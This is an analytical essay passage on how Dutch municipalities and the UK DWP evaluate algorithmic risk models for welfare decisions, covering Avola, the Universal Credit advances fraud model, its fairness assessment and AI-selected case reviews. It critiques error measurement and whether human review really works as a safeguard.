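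The Leiden region began using Avola in August 2025. Its description in the Algorithm Register's *Assess assistance application* repeats Rotterdam's almost word for word, including the sentence about objective data and the claim that the chance of a mistake is small. Leiden adds that an employee always checks the advice. The shared wording suggests that the claim about mistakes came from a template rather than from Leiden's own measurements.

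In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the Avola program in an unnamed Dutch city. They worked with eight people from the city, ombudsman offices and civil society groups. The city's register mentioned an assessment of the program's effects on human rights but did not publish its contents, though the city let the researchers read it.

De Troya and colleagues found no evidence of rights violations, but the city did not track error rates. When asked what measures of error it used, the city said that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached", though without a number it could not know that they were marginal. The researchers attribute the city's limited answers to a lack of expertise or resources, and they acknowledge that the company behind Avola may test it more rigorously than the city reported.

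A legal adviser who took part pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time and have to justify any departure from the advice to quality control staff. If accepting the advice takes two minutes and departing from it takes forty, a caseworker with many applications waiting will depart only when the mistake is glaring. Requiring reasons also usefully discourages departures based on a hunch. The city would have to look at both kinds of case to learn whether the requirement prevents more good departures or more bad ones.

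The city sends each complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case, and de Troya and colleagues warn that this may hide repeated errors. Suppose a wrong rule affects 50 people, and five of them complain, each to a different caseworker. Each caseworker might correct one decision without realising that the rule needs to change.

### The DWP's model for advances

People who claim Universal Credit must wait for their first payment, but can ask for a repayable advance to cover their bills in the meantime. The DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. It used to require every new claimant to attend an appointment in person before paying an advance. Now the model flags requests that look risky, and an employee reviews the evidence and approves or refuses each one.

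DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes the process. The department does not show employees the model's rating or tell them that the model referred the case. It also sends them a control group of other requests, mixed in with the risky ones. This arrangement is better than most of those described so far, because employees cannot defer to a score they never see and the department can compare the model's choices with a random sample.

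The claim that the model is three times better comes from that comparison, in which staff found fraud in about three times as large a share of the model's referrals as of the random sample. The spokesperson's statement to the press left out the random sample, so a reader could easily think the model was three times better than staff. The comparison does not show how the model would do against experienced employees who chose cases themselves.

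The ratio is also a poor guide to how often a referral is right. If staff refuse 2 of every 100 random requests and 6 of every 100 referred by the model, the model does three times better than random selection, but 94 of every 100 people it refers were entitled to their money. If the figures are 20 and 60, the ratio is the same but most of the referrals are correct. The DWP does not disclose how widely it uses the model, arguing that publication could help fraudsters.

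A more serious problem is that the DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee refuses the request. The DWP trained the model on the outcomes of earlier requests, which presumably include refusals by staff. If employees often mistake unfamiliar foreign documents for forgeries, the model may learn to refer people who have such documents. Employees will then refuse these requests too, and the DWP will count each referral as correct. The employee's decision cannot be an independent check on the model if the DWP also uses it to measure whether the model was right.

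The department could deal with this by having experienced investigators re-examine a random sample of refusals. It could also report how many refusals claimants successfully challenged. In its record, the department states only that people can appeal in the usual way, with no separate process for cases the model referred. It entered "N/A" under required training.

The published savings are small. Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. That is a saving of roughly £700 a request, but only if the refusals were right. Trendall calculates that the refusals amount to less than 0.2% of advances, and reports that the DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model. Schofield credited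 the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud.

Dedyaev's general explanation is that agencies publish figures like these because money saved is easy to count and to use in a budget, while harm an agency avoided is much harder to present.

### What the fairness assessment found

The DWP also published a fairness assessment in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025). It compared how often the model flagged people in each group with how often staff then refused them. The model flagged some older age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, but staff refused a smaller share of those it flagged.

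Suppose the model flags 20 of every 1,000 older people and 10 of every 1,000 people aged 35 to 44, and staff then refuse 6 of the older people and 5 of the younger ones. Fourteen older people would have gone through an unnecessary check, compared with five younger people. The DWP concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and decided to retrain it.

The model also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff refused about the same share of each group once it had flagged them. The DWP treated this as another reason to retrain the model. Equal shares could mean that the model flagged both groups on equally strong grounds. But staff can see the claimant's details, though not the score. If they were more willing to refuse non-UK nationals, the shares could be equal even if the model flagged non-UK nationals on weaker grounds.

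The department kept using the model while it planned the retraining, and said its crucial safeguard was that a person always reviews the evidence. This is a reasonable defence for people whom the model wrongly flags and staff then approve. Their median delay was one day longer than for people whose requests went through automatically. A day matters to someone with no money for food, but it is far less serious than a refusal. The defence is much weaker for anyone whom staff wrongly refused, because the assessment counts that person as a fraudster whom the model correctly flagged.

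The assessment measured only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because too few of the people flagged had answered the department's optional questions about the others, such as race. The IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, asked the DWP about bias after people raised concerns about nationality and ethnic origin. The department showed it classified data, which the IMA said gave it assurance (IMA, 2026). Such outside scrutiny is useful, but claimants and their lawyers cannot examine the evidence themselves.

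These results cover the year to March 2025. The DWP has since written to MPs about a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 10 July 2026).

### Choosing which claims to review

The DWP is now testing AI on people who already receive Universal Credit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026) reports that a model helps identify claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether an award is correct. The DWP says the AI will only help select cases and staff will make all the decisions. Researchers have warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

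Four weeks earlier, the DWP had answered a question from Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). He asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The DWP replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave none of the figures and listed its other measures against fraud, including the expansion of Targeted Case Reviews.

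That answer can be reconciled with the test. Reviewing an award for accuracy is different from investigating fraud, and an employee looks at the case before any investigation. The advances model refers requests for an advance, which the department may not regard as claims. But Spencer's questions about results apply equally to a model that selects people for review. Even if an employee makes every later decision, people need to know how often the model's selections are justified, and for whom.

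The claim that staff decide also covers only part of what happens to the claimant. An employee may decide fairly whether an award is correct, but by then the claimant has already had to go through the review. If the model mostly selects people whose awards are right, careful staff will leave those awards unchanged, but the claimants will still have faced the worry and paperwork. To defend the selection, the DWP would need to show that the model finds more errors than random selection or experienced staff would, and that it does not put some groups through many more needless reviews than others.

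The department already has most of the method it needs to test whether its staff are a safeguard. As it does with advances, it could choose some claims at random and keep staff from knowing which ones the model picked. A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first result could then check a sample of the decisions. Suppose staff cut or stop 300 of the 1,000 awards the model selects. If second reviewers would reverse 10 of those 300 decisions, the department can reasonably tell claimants that its staff are a safeguard. If they would reverse 120, it can't, even though a person made every decision.
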